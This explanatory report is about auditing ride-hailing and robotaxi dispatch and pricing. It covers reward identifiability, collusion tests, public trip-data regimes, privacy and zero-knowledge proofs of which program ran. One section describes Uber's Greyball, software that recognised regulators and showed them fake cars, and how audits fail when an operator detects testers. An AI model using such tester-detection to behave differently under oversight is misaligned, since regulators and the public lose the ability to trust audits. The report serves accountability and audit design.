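Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a precise result for an agent that usually picks the best option but sometimes picks others. Let π(*a*|*s*) be how often it takes action *a* in situation *s*, let *P* be the chance that this leads to situation *s′*, and let λ measure how random its choices are. For any function *v* that gives each situation a value, exactly one reward function makes the observed behavior optimal and *v* the true value of each situation:

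$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

Even an observer who knows π, *P*, γ and λ exactly can choose *v* freely, and every choice gives a reward that fits the behavior perfectly. If a situation is a zone and an hour of the week, a city with 100 zones has 16,800 values that observation alone can't determine. These values correspond to the location values in a dispatch score. An outsider who sees cars favor trips to the airport can't tell whether the software puts a high reward on those trips or a high value on having a car there.

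Later work shows how far the ambiguity goes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if potential shaping is combined with multiplying all rewards by a positive number, the total reward of any sequence of actions is multiplied by that number and shifted by a constant. The $2-a-mile fleets are an example of the multiplication. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to more general settings and shows that behavior also can't reveal the rewards for situations that never arise, such as trips in a part of town that a fleet never enters.

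A change in a fleet's circumstances can narrow down its possible objectives. Cao and colleagues prove that if the same reward drives behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or under two sufficiently different discount factors, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant. Waymo's suspension of freeway rides in May 2026 might be such a change, because the fleet had a different road network afterward. With complete records from before and after, an analyst might rule out most of the objectives that fit the earlier period. If no single reward fit both periods, either the objective had changed or the software wasn't maximizing a reward in the way the theorem assumes.

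In practice, outsiders don't have those records, demand changes with the season, and small errors in estimating the fleet's behavior can become large errors in the inferred reward. But most of the reward functions the theorem allows are strange ones that no company would choose. A city that only wants to know whether an operator puts revenue ahead of completed trips has a much easier problem than one that has to rule out every alternative.

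### What outsiders can still test

Outsiders can refute a stated goal without knowing the real one. Uber had said it used surge pricing to bring out drivers and to put off some riders. Chen and colleagues compared times when one area had a higher surge multiplier than its neighbors with times when all the areas had the same one. The share of cars that had newly appeared in the surging area rose by 3.7% on average, but in five of the six areas they studied, cars already there were also more likely to leave. The drop in pickups was more noticeable. This supports Uber's claim about riders better than its claim about drivers, at least over a few minutes and a few blocks. Surge pricing might still bring out more drivers over a whole city or evening.

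A single odd decision rarely refutes a claim about dispatch. If an operator says it sends the nearest free car, and a rider sees a closer one drive past, that car may have been low on charge. A hundred such cases in one district and none downtown would be much harder to explain.

A rule about results is easier to check because testers don't need to know what the software maximizes. For example, a rule might require that 90% of requests in every zone get a car within ten minutes. Testers could make 100 requests in one zone and fail the zone if fewer than 85 get a car in time. A fleet that just meets the rule would fail this test by chance about 4% of the time, while one that serves only 80% of requests in time would fail about 87% of the time.

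Outsiders can also tell when a fleet's behavior changed, if someone was already keeping records. In February 2015, 90% of the surges that Chen and colleagues saw lasted a multiple of five minutes. By April, 40% lasted less than a minute, so the researchers knew something in Uber's system had changed, but only Uber could tell them it was a bug. Calacci and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of Uber's new driver pay formula from everything else that happened in those years, because Uber didn't publish when each region moved from a fixed commission to a variable one.

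### Testing prices from the seller's records

Some tests need the operator's logs but not its code. One concerns collusion. Pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the companies that use them, while American courts generally look for an agreement. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose to examine the prices instead. A competing seller charges whatever earns it the most, given what its rivals charge. The auditor therefore calculates how much more the seller could have earned by consistently replacing one price with another, a quantity called calibrated regret:

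$$\max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

Here *p* is the price in round *t*, *c* is the cost of providing one ride, and *x* is the number of rides the seller would sell at a given price. The replacement rule σ might be "whenever you charged $20, charge $18 instead". If the regret shrinks toward zero over time, the seller counts as plausibly not colluding.

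In an invented market, an operator charges $20 every evening.

| Fare | Rides an hour | Profit if a ride costs $8 | Profit if a ride costs $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 100 | $1,200 | $800 |
| $18 | 130 | $1,300 | $780 |

If a ride costs $8 to provide, the operator is giving up $100 an hour by not cutting its fare. One explanation is that it expects its rivals to keep their fares high as long as it does. If a ride costs $12, or anything above about $11.33, the operator is already charging the more profitable of the two fares and passes the test.

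The test checks each price separately because sellers vary prices using what they know about demand. An operator that charges $12 at noon and $20 in the evening might do worse with any single all-day price, so it would pass a test that compared its results only with those of single prices. Calibrated regret can still detect that $18 would have been better in the evening.

The method assumes that the seller's cost per ride stays constant and that the auditor knows a range containing it. The auditor uses whichever cost in that range makes the regret smallest, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. The logs must also record the probability of every price the software might have charged in each round, and every price must have some chance of being used. If the software charges $18 at random one time in ten, the auditor can multiply the results of those rounds by ten to estimate what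 would have happened if it had always charged $18. The auditor doesn't need the competitors' records.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes the requirement that the seller try every price. For a price the seller never used, the auditor assumes the worst result that fits the data. In the paper's simulations, a seller whose software had learned to charge too much failed the audit when the cost range was narrow and accurate, but passed when the range extended far above its true cost. An auditor would therefore have to investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry.

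The test would be hard to apply to a ride-hailing fleet because the cost of a ride varies. Sending a car to one rider means giving up a fare from another, and that loss is much larger at rush hour than at midnight. A high rush-hour fare could therefore come from collusion or from a shortage of cars.

The test also doesn't show whether prices are fair. A lone robotaxi operator that charged the full monopoly fare would pass, because the definition treats maximizing one's own profit as legitimate. An operator that kept fares low to win customers, as Uber apparently did in Houston in 2017, could fail, because it would have earned more at the time by charging more. The method is therefore more useful for checking a company's claims about its objective than for judging its fares. If an operator said it was holding fares below the most profitable level, large and persistent regret from charging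 too little would support the claim.

### When the operator recognizes the tester

These tests work only if the operator treats testers like everyone else. Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner until they ended. In March 2017, the New York Times revealed that Uber had similarly used a software tool called Greyball to avoid regulators in cities where its service was banned or under scrutiny. According to Fortune (2017), Uber identified officials by tracking how they used the app and tracing their credit cards. It then showed them a fake version of the app with "ghost cars" and restricted service near municipal offices.

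Uber started operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without a permit. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that the company had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and had denied 29 ride requests from enforcement officers in two weeks. One city employee booked four rides outside a concert hall within half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled. The city described the cancellations in a court filing that December, but the newspaper report that explained them came more than two years later.

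Uber announced on March 8, 2017, that it would stop using Greyball against officials. Portland didn't fine the company, according to The Drive's *Uber Used ‘Greyball’ Software to Evade 16 Government Officials, Portland Probe Finds*.

The Portland Bureau of Transportation then looked for signs that Uber or Lyft had continued the evasion after April 2015. Since then, its officers had checked drivers in two ways. In the city they ordered rides through the apps, so a company that recognized them could have sent its best drivers. At the airport they walked up to cars in the waiting lot without using the apps. Drivers failed at similar rates and for similar reasons in both places, and customer complaints showed no suspicious pattern. The bureau found no evidence of evasion in that period but added that "it is inherently difficult to prove a negative."

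The comparison was clever, but it covered only drivers and their paperwork. If an app had shown officers shorter waits or lower fares than it showed other riders, the airport checks wouldn't have revealed it.

When an operator can recognize a test, a pass shows only how it treats people it believes are testing it, though a failure is still informative. In their study of Uber, Chen and colleagues considered whether the company might have detected their accounts and sent them false data, but thought it much more likely that Uber would have banned them. They couldn't have known that Uber had been deceiving officials in Portland a few months earlier. Their accounts would have been easy to spot, since they opened the app for days on end and never took a ride. Still, there is good reason to trust the data, because the researchers found a bug in it that Uber's engineers confirmed.

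FairFare has a different protection: many of its trips took place before the tool existed, so Uber couldn't have altered them to influence the research. Future trips are less protected, because Uber could learn who takes part, through a court order for example, and treat those drivers differently.

A city can get the same protection by choosing which rides to examine after they have happened. It can also use ordinary rides to check the operator's reports. Portland's transportation bureau regularly checked that a small sample of actual rides appeared in the data companies had submitted, according to Portland Audit Services. If a company left out 5% of its rides at random, a sample of 60 would include at least one left-out ride about 95% of the time. This works only if the company can't guess which rides are in the sample, so the riders should use their own accounts and travel when and where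 they normally would.

Robotaxis will make some of these methods unusable because they have no drivers to share pay records, as drivers did for FairFare and the Oxford study, or to answer an inspector's questions while waiting. Outsiders will be left with what riders see in the app, what people see on the street, and what the operator must report. But it will be easier to tell who is responsible for the behavior they observe, because it comes from the operator alone. In Portland, the officers outside the concert hall could not tell whether four drivers had changed their minds or the company had turned them away.

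## What can regulators and citizens see today?

Licensing rules in several places require operators to report on their trips. California collects reports from robotaxi companies. New York City and Chicago collect them from ride-hailing companies with human drivers, and publish a row of data for each completed trip. Other cities use the Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a shared format in which companies send local governments data on where their vehicles are and what they are doing. MDS covers ride-hailing vehicles, robotaxis, scooters and bikes. More than 180 cities use it, according to a presentation to Washington State's transportation commission.

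| | California: robotaxis | New York City: large ride-hailing companies | Chicago: ride-hailing | MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that went unserved | Yes | No | No | Probably only if a car had accepted |
| Rider's wait | Unclear | Yes | No | If the city requires it |
| Fare | Apparently not | Yes, with the driver's pay | Yes, to the nearest $2.50 | If the city requires it |
| Empty miles | Yes | Not in the trip file | No | Yes, from vehicle locations |
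| Location | ZIP code and census tract | One of about 260 zones | Census tract or a larger area | Exact |
| Who sees it | The CPUC in full, the public in part | Anyone | Anyone | The city |
| How soon | A month after each quarter | About two months later | In batches, some months later | Almost immediately |

### What California asks of robotaxi companies

The CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires operators that charge for rides to file a row of data for every trip, including requests that never became rides. Each row gives the trip's time, miles, ZIP code and census tract (a district of a few thousand people), and the car's identification number, fuel type and wheelchair access. New York and Chicago publish nothing about failed requests. Even California's data leaves out people who never made a request.

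It is less clear whether the rows show how long riders waited, because the CPUC lists "passenger trip time", which may not include the moment of the request. Companies in the pilot program, which test robotaxis without charging riders, do report a waiting time, but it measures how long each car waits between passengers, according to the CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*.

The CPUC apparently doesn't receive fare data. Its description of the trip data doesn't mention fares, and Smith and Wansley, the law professors who want fares to be transparent, also treat the fare as a field that regulators would have to add. The CPUC concluded in 2024 that trip data would allow it to judge whether operators do business in a nondiscriminatory way. But without fares, it could find that a district got fewer cars, not that its residents paid more.

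CPUC staff might be able to add a fare field to the reporting form without a new commission decision. They can ask an operator for more data at any time, and the 2024 decision lets them add fields to the form. Waymo and Cruise objected that this handed policymaking to staff. New fields must build on categories the commission has already set, so Waymo could argue that a fare field goes beyond them.

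The public gets a less detailed version. When an operator claims confidentiality, it also files a copy with cells replaced by "REDACTED", and the CPUC posts that copy. As of the 2024 decision, no company had claimed confidentiality for its pilot reports, so anyone could read how long each test car sat idle and how many people it carried. For the commercial service, Waymo and Cruise had claimed confidentiality for some of their data on trips, incidents and charging. The public could therefore see more detail about a few test cars than about the commercial fleet.

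The CPUC has put off ruling on these confidentiality claims for years. It had a draft resolution on robotaxi confidentiality by January 2023, and San Francisco's agencies commented on it, according to a list of filings kept by the SFMTA, the city's transportation agency. In April 2024 the CPUC still described the claims on every commercial report since 2022 as "currently under review". That November it postponed the question again because companies hadn't yet had a chance to make claims about the new kinds of data. Platform Aeronaut's *California CPUC AV Reporting*, an independent tracker, had imported almost 24 million rows of filings by September 2026. It counted 134 vehicles, using each operator's latest filing with usable identifiers, though Waymo alone runs thousands.

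Redaction also makes mistakes harder to catch. In July 2022 Waymo corrected mileage totals in its pilot reports that had wrongly included miles from test drives and from cars that only its employees could hail. In 2024 it corrected an overcount of citations and collisions. An outsider with only monthly totals would have had little chance of noticing either error.

The reports also arrive slowly. A ride on January 1 doesn't have to appear in a filing until May 1. San Francisco asked for monthly reports, but the companies called that too burdensome, and Cruise said it would have to hire more people. The CPUC kept the quarterly schedule.

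### Rides with a driver are easier to see

New York's file lists the request, pickup and drop-off times, zones, distance, fare, surcharges and driver pay for each completed Uber or Lyft trip. Anyone can use it to calculate the average wait in a neighborhood or the driver's share of a fare. The file has no code for the driver or the car, so an outsider can't follow a car from one trip to the next and add up its empty miles. The Taxi and Limousine Commission calculates utilization from data it doesn't publish.

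Chicago's file has fares and areas but no request times, so it can't show how long riders waited. The city rounds the times it does publish to the nearest 15 minutes and hides the census tract when very few trips share it. The file also omits drivers' identities, as New York's does.

In August 2025 the CPUC settled the same kind of dispute over Uber and Lyft that it has left open for Waymo. Kjos reports in *The CPUC Adopts Final Decision Mandating Transparency for Transportation Companies* that the companies must now make public, in their annual reports, each ride's fare, the ZIP codes and census tracts of its pickup and drop-off, its time to within 30 minutes, and the miles driven in each phase. Exact coordinates, drivers' names and drivers' pay stay confidential. The companies can no longer file blanket requests for secrecy.

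Disclosure took a long time. A December 2023 decision covered reports going back to 2014, and the 2025 decision covered those from 2021 to 2024. Still, Californians can now look up what people pay to leave a poor neighborhood in an Uber, but not in a Waymo.

Unlike the other three regimes, MDS is only a data format. A city has to require companies to use it, for example as a permit condition, and can choose which parts to ask for. The ride-hailing version has fields for the request time, the wait and the fare. It also tracks vehicles between trips, so city staff can calculate empty miles street by street, which the public can't do under any of the other regimes. But its records are organized by vehicle, so a request that no vehicle accepted probably isn't recorded. Residents see only what the city decides to publish.

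### The blackout of December 20

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. By about 5 p.m. the cars were sending an unusual number of these requests, the answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

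In January the CPUC asked Waymo how many of its cars had stopped and for how long. At a hearing on January 9 the company claimed that its stoppage data was confidential. Three days later the judge in the case required any party that wanted to withhold an answer to file a motion, a declaration with detailed facts behind each confidentiality claim, and a complete copy under seal (Mason (2026), in *E-mail Ruling Party Responses to Questions from January 6, 2026 E-mail Ruling*).

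On January 30 Waymo (2026) voluntarily published some of the figures. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops the car then drove on by itself, and in the rest people retrieved it. Waymo said it was not giving up its confidentiality claims over the same kind of data in its quarterly reports.

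It didn't report how long the stops lasted. If each lasted two minutes, they would add up to 53 hours, but the true total could be several times that.

Waymo argued that the count was a poor guide to its cars' effect on traffic because it included stops caused by congestion, other drivers and ordinary merging. The company also said that only an expert looking at each stop could tell whether the car had needed help. In 2024, Waymo and an industry group had similarly warned that the public could misread such data, but the CPUC called that concern premature.

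San Francisco replied on February 13 in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments. Using phone calls and staff reports, the city had counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Stalled Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and a transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

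The SFMTA admitted that these records were incomplete, since staff had been busy with the emergency, and that it was hard to separate the effect of the cars from that of the outage. Its complaint was that better records existed and it couldn't see them. For every stop of two minutes or more, an operator must tell the CPUC:

- the exact place, and the times the stop began and ended;
- whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a transit vehicle, a fire station, emergency responders or a crosswalk;
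- whether a passenger was inside, and whether that ride reached its destination;
- how the stop ended and, if staff went to the car, when they set out and arrived.

The reports covering December were due on February 1, twelve days before the city filed its reply. The city wanted them so it could plan for larger emergencies, for instance by checking whether Waymo's depots were too close to critical services. It asked the CPUC to reject confidentiality claims over stoppages and to publish a list of the public fields.

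Waymo is right that a bare count can mislead, since a car held up at a merge and a car blocking a fire engine each add one to the total. Detailed rows would distinguish the two cases, so the problem with counts is a reason to release more data. The expert review that Waymo described could also happen jointly, as the city proposed. The privacy case for withholding this data is weak, since most of it concerns a car standing on a public street. Where a passenger was aboard, the operator could blur the location.

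There seems to have been no ruling on the dispute, and the draft robotaxi decision that the CPUC issued in September 2026 doesn't address it. On April 28 the Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The rules expand reporting on immobilized cars and require companies to be able to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The state will get more data as a result, but the city may not. A bill in Congress, the AV Safety Data Act, would make companies publish their driverless mileage and incidents such as unplanned stops. A House subcommittee considered it in January, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA 2026).

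### Trade secrets

Operators also argue that trip data would reveal trade secrets. A rival could use it to learn which neighborhoods produce the most rides and how well Waymo's software places its cars. *Opening Comments of the San Francisco County Transportation Authority* (2025) supported the CPUC's conclusion that Uber, Lyft and others had failed to justify keeping most of their trip data secret. Since that decision, Waymo can study where Uber's and Lyft's riders go and what they pay, but Uber and Lyft can't do the same with Waymo's riders.

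Waymo has one better argument for confidentiality than the ride-hailing companies had. It reports quarterly and they report annually, so a rival would get fresher information from Waymo's reports. Publishing the detailed rows a year late would remove most of that difference and still let an outsider check whether a neighborhood had poor service.

### How a trip record identifies someone

The privacy objection is more serious. According to the CPUC, in 2020, before it set its first reporting rules for commercial robotaxis, companies told it that a few trips could be enough to identify a rider, that thieves could steal the data, and that worried customers might ride less.

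In 2014 New York City released records of its 2013 taxi trips, with no passenger names and with the cab numbers scrambled. An engineer worked out the original numbers within hours, because there were few enough possible numbers to try them all. Someone else then read cab numbers from photographs of celebrities getting into cabs, and looked up where they had gone and what they had paid.

A robotaxi's license plate would work the same way. A random code for each car, changed daily, would break the link to photographs but still let an auditor follow a car from one trip to the next, which is necessary for measuring empty miles by area.

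Trip records can reveal where a passenger went even after the car's identity is removed. Suppose you see your neighbor leave in a robotaxi at 7:40 on a Tuesday. If the records give exact times and addresses, you can find the ride and see that it ended at a cancer clinic. If they give only the census tract and the half hour, you might find three rides with three possible destinations. But if your neighbor makes the same trip every Tuesday, four weeks of records will probably show only one destination that appears every week.

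The SFCTA argues that companies' evidence shows only that a trip is unique in the data, not that anyone could tell whose it was. A unique row is harmless in the hands of someone who knows nothing about the rider. The people most likely to know something are neighbors, relatives, employers and stalkers, and a rider may most want to hide the trip from them. In 2020 a CPUC ruling found that Uber and Lyft hadn't shown how area data could identify a particular person. That was reasonable for a busy ZIP code, but in a quiet tract, people who regularly make the same trip do risk being identified.

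### What privacy protection costs an auditor

The usual protection is to report data for larger areas. The SFCTA opposed an early version of the Uber and Lyft decision that would have made only ZIP codes public. San Francisco has just 32 ZIP codes, the largest covering nearly five square miles, and at least 19 in the Bay Area cross county lines. ZIP codes alone can't show which streets the cars used. Large areas also hide differences in service. In the earlier example of two zones, riders waited 3.8 minutes in the busy zone and 8.5 in the quiet one. If both zones were in a single ZIP code, the public would see only an average of 4.3 minutes.

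Hiding small groups is worse for an audit of service redlining, because the missing locations come mostly from the places where poor service is most likely. Suppose a publisher removes the location of any trip that shares its area and quarter hour with fewer than two others. The busy zone, with 90 rides an hour, would lose almost no locations. The quiet zone, with ten rides an hour, would lose the locations of about 29% of its trips.

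When fares are rounded to the nearest $2.50, a $12 ride and a $13.20 ride look the same, so a comparison of two riders on one route would miss the difference. The errors mostly cancel out over many trips, though, and an average of 100 fares would typically be off by about seven cents. Rounding times hurts a study of surge pricing more. In Chicago's file, rides at 6:08 and 6:22 both appear at 6:15, although Uber was recalculating its surge every five minutes when researchers watched it in 2015. An operator could round the clock time but report the wait to the nearest minute, which would protect the rider and keep the number an auditor needs most.

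Delaying the release of trip data prevents people from using it to follow a rider in real time, but they can still look up past trips. The delay matters little for a yearly fairness check but a good deal in an emergency. After the San Francisco blackout, for example, the detailed reports weren't due for six weeks.

The publisher could also split the file into two tables, one showing waits and failed requests by pickup area and the other showing them by destination. No row would then link your neighbor's home to their clinic. An auditor could still test service into and out of a poor district, but could no longer compare fares for the same trip or estimate which roads the cars used.

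For those questions, a few approved researchers could work with the exact records under a confidentiality agreement. But nobody else could repeat their analysis, and the agency or company granting access could turn away its critics.

### Which claims an outsider could check

The table below lists claims an operator might make. "California" means the redacted robotaxi reports that the public sees. The MDS column shows what city staff could check, because residents can see only what the city publishes.

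| Claim | California | New York City | Chicago | MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilization** | | | | |
| "Our cars carry passengers for most of their miles" | Yes, statewide | Only from the regulator's averages | No | Yes |
| "Our empty cars keep off busy streets" | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Surge pricing** | | | | |
| "Drivers share in higher fares" | Doesn't apply | Yes | No | If the city requires pay data |
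| "Fares rise only when cars are scarce" | No | Partly, from fares and waits | No | If the city requires fares |
| "Everyone pays the same for the same trip" | No | Partly, for similar trips | Only large average gaps | If the city requires fares |
| **Service redlining** | | | | |
| "We pick up in every neighborhood" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Waits are similar everywhere" | No | Yes, for completed rides | No | If the city requires waits |
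| "We fail no more requests in poorer areas" | No, though the CPUC could check | No | No | Probably not |

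## Could the public check the algorithm itself?

Trip records can't show whether a claim such as "everyone pays the same for the same trip" is true, because that depends on how the software uses its inputs. Checking such a claim requires an inside audit, in which someone gets access to the operator's code, logs or simulator. The tools for this exist, and operators already use some of them on their own software. But no regulator seems to have published an inside audit of a live dispatch system, and the legal rights that drivers have won in Europe give them little more than explanations.

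### Documents, code and test queries

Company documents are the easiest evidence to obtain. Design notes, emails and reports on experiments can show what managers wanted, which code can't. Records of launch decisions are probably the most useful. Suppose a company tested two versions of its dispatch software. One raised revenue but lengthened waits in outlying districts, and the other shortened those waits and left revenue flat. If the company launched the first, that is better evidence of its objective than a mission statement. But documents can't prove that today's software does what they describe.

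*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argues that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Most people can't read code, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Software that learns is harder still, because its code contains only the learning method, while the decision rule comes from the data. A reviewer could probably find the scoring formula in a dispatch program within a day, but whether the program sends cars to an outlying district would still depend on thousands of learned location values that aren't in the code.

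Code review is better at showing what information a program receives. If a fare program receives neither a rider's past purchases nor anything calculated from them, it can't base the fare on them.

An auditor using test queries runs made-up requests through the operator's program, changing one thing at a time. This could help settle a dispute now before a Dutch court. In September 2026, Uber drivers filed a claim in Amsterdam alleging that the company's software sets a personalized rate for each ride. According to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, they fear that it pushes pay down to the least each driver will accept, and say it has offered drivers different pay for the same job. Uber rejects the allegations and says it doesn't use a driver's history of accepting or rejecting trips to personalize pay.

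Drivers can't easily test Uber's statement from outside, because conditions change between one offer and the next. An auditor with access to the program could submit the same trip twice, with the same cars nearby and the same demand, and change only the driver's history. If the pay differed, the statement would be wrong. If the pay stayed the same, the result would cover only the cases the auditor tried, and a program with just 30 yes-or-no inputs has over a billion possible cases.

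### Replaying a day

A replay checks decisions about real riders rather than the invented ones used in test queries. The operator logs each round of matching, including the open requests, the free cars, the current location values and any random numbers the software used. The auditor reruns the program on the logged inputs and compares the result with the logged decision.

If the replay matches the recorded decision, the program accounts for it. If not, something else intervened, such as a bug, an employee's override or a hidden rule for certain accounts, like Uber's Greyball. But a replay can't show what the program is meant to maximize. The two invented fleets, one maximizing revenue and the other passenger-miles, chose the same trips at $2 a mile, so both would pass.

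The auditor can learn what the objective does by running a different one on the same day's requests. Suppose, for simplicity, that pickups take no time, and that the log shows one free car downtown at six o'clock and these requests.

| Request | Time | Trip | Length | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6:00 | Downtown to the airport | 30 minutes | $45 |
| B | 6:00 | Downtown to the east side | 10 minutes | $14 |
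| C | 6:10 | East side to downtown | 10 minutes | $14 |
| D | 6:20 | Within downtown | 10 minutes | $12 |

The live software maximizes fares over the hour, so it takes A. The car earns $45 and spends the next half hour driving back empty. The auditor reruns the hour with software that maximizes completed rides. This time the car takes B, C and D, earns $40 and drives no empty miles. Maximizing fares earned the operator $5 more, but it left two more people without a car and put an empty car on the airport road. An auditor could rerun a day for a whole city in the same way and report how each objective affects every other measure.

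This method can also expose an empty promise, such as the $9 bonus that an operator quietly takes back when the car leaves the neglected district. The auditor would rerun the day without the bonus or the deduction. If every car went to the same place as before, the bonus did nothing.

A rerun becomes less certain as it goes on. After the first decision that differs from the log, the cars are in different places, and the auditor needs a simulator to estimate what would have happened next. Someone who saw a twelve-minute wait and closed the app might have stayed for a four-minute one. Human drivers add more uncertainty because they may not follow instructions. Wang and Fielbaum compared two ways of repositioning empty cars in a simulated Manhattan, and both earned the platform about the same profit when drivers followed every instruction. When drivers knew the rules and pursued their own income,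 profit rose by 10–12% under the method that forecasts demand but not under the one that reacts to lost requests. An auditor who assumed that drivers always follow instructions would have rated the methods about equal. Robotaxis do follow them, so reruns should be more reliable for robotaxi fleets.

Operators wouldn't have to start from scratch, because the simulator Didi used to set its dispatch weights already does much of what an auditor would need.

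### Proving which program ran

An auditor who replays a log has to trust that the program being tested is the one that runs the fleet, and the public has to trust the auditor. Kroll and colleagues point out that even when a rule is open, people can still wonder whether it was used in their own case. They propose designing software so that its owner can prove it followed an announced set of rules and applied them consistently in each case, a property they call procedural regularity. They applied the idea to the US State Department's visa lottery, and the same steps would work for a dispatch program.

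The operator first publishes a fingerprint of its program, including the weights and location values. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a hash function computes from a file of any size. Changing one digit in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. The operator can keep the program secret, but if it later swaps in another, the new program won't match the published fingerprint.

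Before hashing, the operator has to add a long random number and keep it secret. Otherwise, if it hashed a single weight between 0.00 and 1.00, anyone could hash all 101 possible values and see which one matched. New York's scrambled cab numbers failed in much the same way. With the random number added, the fingerprint is called a commitment. A commitment must be binding, meaning the sender can't later claim it stood for something else, and hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about its contents (*Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation*, 2026).

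Next, the operator logs every decision and publishes a fingerprint of the log each hour. It computes each fingerprint from that hour's log plus the previous fingerprint, so changing an old entry would alter every fingerprint after it. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), from MIT, proposes using a public blockchain to stop anyone from back-dating records.

The auditor then draws requests at random from the log, after the operator has committed to a program. If the operator knew beforehand which requests would be drawn, it could write a program that treated those riders well. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which examines how cryptographic certificates can fail, uses the same sequence of committing, sampling and proving. It also distinguishes how a model behaves on everyone from how it behaves on the sample, because even with a flawless proof about the sample,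 a bad model can pass or a good one can fail by chance.

Finally, the operator shows that the committed program produces the logged decision for each sampled round. It could let the auditor rerun the program or give a mathematical proof.

### How many trips to draw

If a share *p* of requests break a rule and the auditor draws *n* at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

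| Share of requests that break the rule | 100 drawn | 300 drawn | 3,000 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

The sample size needed hardly depends on the number of trips, so 300 draws work about as well for half a million trips as for 20,000. But a sample with no violations doesn't prove that the software never breaks the rule. At half a million trips a week, a 1% failure rate means 5,000 bad trips, and 300 draws would miss all of them one time in twenty.

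Where the auditor samples also matters. Suppose 2% of a city's requests come from one poor district, and the software breaks the rule on half of them. Those violations are 1% of all requests, so a sample of 300 requests from across the city would turn up about three, which might look like scattered bugs. A sample of ten from the district alone would turn up about five. The auditor should also sample from all requests, including failed ones.

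### Proofs that keep the program secret

*Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents* (2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof as a way for one party to convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a color-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks you whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same color, you would be guessing, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

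For dispatch, let *c* be the published commitment, *x* the logged round and *y* the logged decision. The weights and location values *m* are secret, and so is the random number ω. The matching procedure *f* can be public, since Didi and Lyft have already described theirs. The operator proves that it knows an *m* and an ω for which both of these hold:

$$c=\text{Commit}(m;\,\omega)\qquad\text{and}\qquad y=f(m,x)$$

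The auditor learns that the committed numbers produced the decision without learning the numbers themselves. The most compact versions, called zk-SNARKs, produce one short proof that a regulator, a newspaper, a drivers' union or anyone else can check much faster than they could rerun the program.

Kroll and colleagues note that these techniques can also show that a decision did not depend on a particular attribute, such as race in a loan application. An operator under a rider-neutral fare rule could use them to prove that its fare program never used the rider's identity or history.

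Dispatch is a fairly good candidate because it is easier to check the best matching than to find it. Suppose two cars and two requests have these scores:

| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request A | 8 | 6 |
| Request B | 5 | 1 |

The software sends car 2 to A and car 1 to B, for a total of 11. It can prove that no other matching does better by attaching a number to each row and column: 6 for A, 3 for B, 2 for car 1 and 0 for car 2. In every cell, the row's number plus the column's number is at least the score. A matching uses each row and column at most once, so no matching can total more than 6 + 3 + 2 + 0 = 11. The Hungarian method produces these numbers as it runs, so the proof has to cover only the scores and a few additions and comparisons.

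### What it would cost

Nobody seems to have published what it would cost to prove a ride-hailing dispatch decision. The nearest recent work concerns other kinds of model. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) tests whether a hidden model's confidence matches its accuracy. The company commits to its model and then proves each prediction on examples that the auditor supplies, so the company can't choose easy ones. The company can't falsify the result and the auditor learns only the outcome, even if either tries to cheat. A regulator could adapt this by supplying invented dispatch rounds as the examples.

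*Hermes Seal* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to autonomous vehicles. It tests an object-detection model on a fixed set of images and reveals only whether the model passes. To pass, the model must meet public thresholds for how many of its detections are right and how many of the real objects it finds. The test does not cover where the operator sends its cars.

Proving only a sample of rounds would take less computing. Suppose that proving one round took an hour of computing, an invented and perhaps pessimistic figure. One machine could then prove 300 sampled rounds in 12 and a half days. Software that matches every five seconds runs 17,280 rounds a day, and proving them all would take 720 machines working around the clock.

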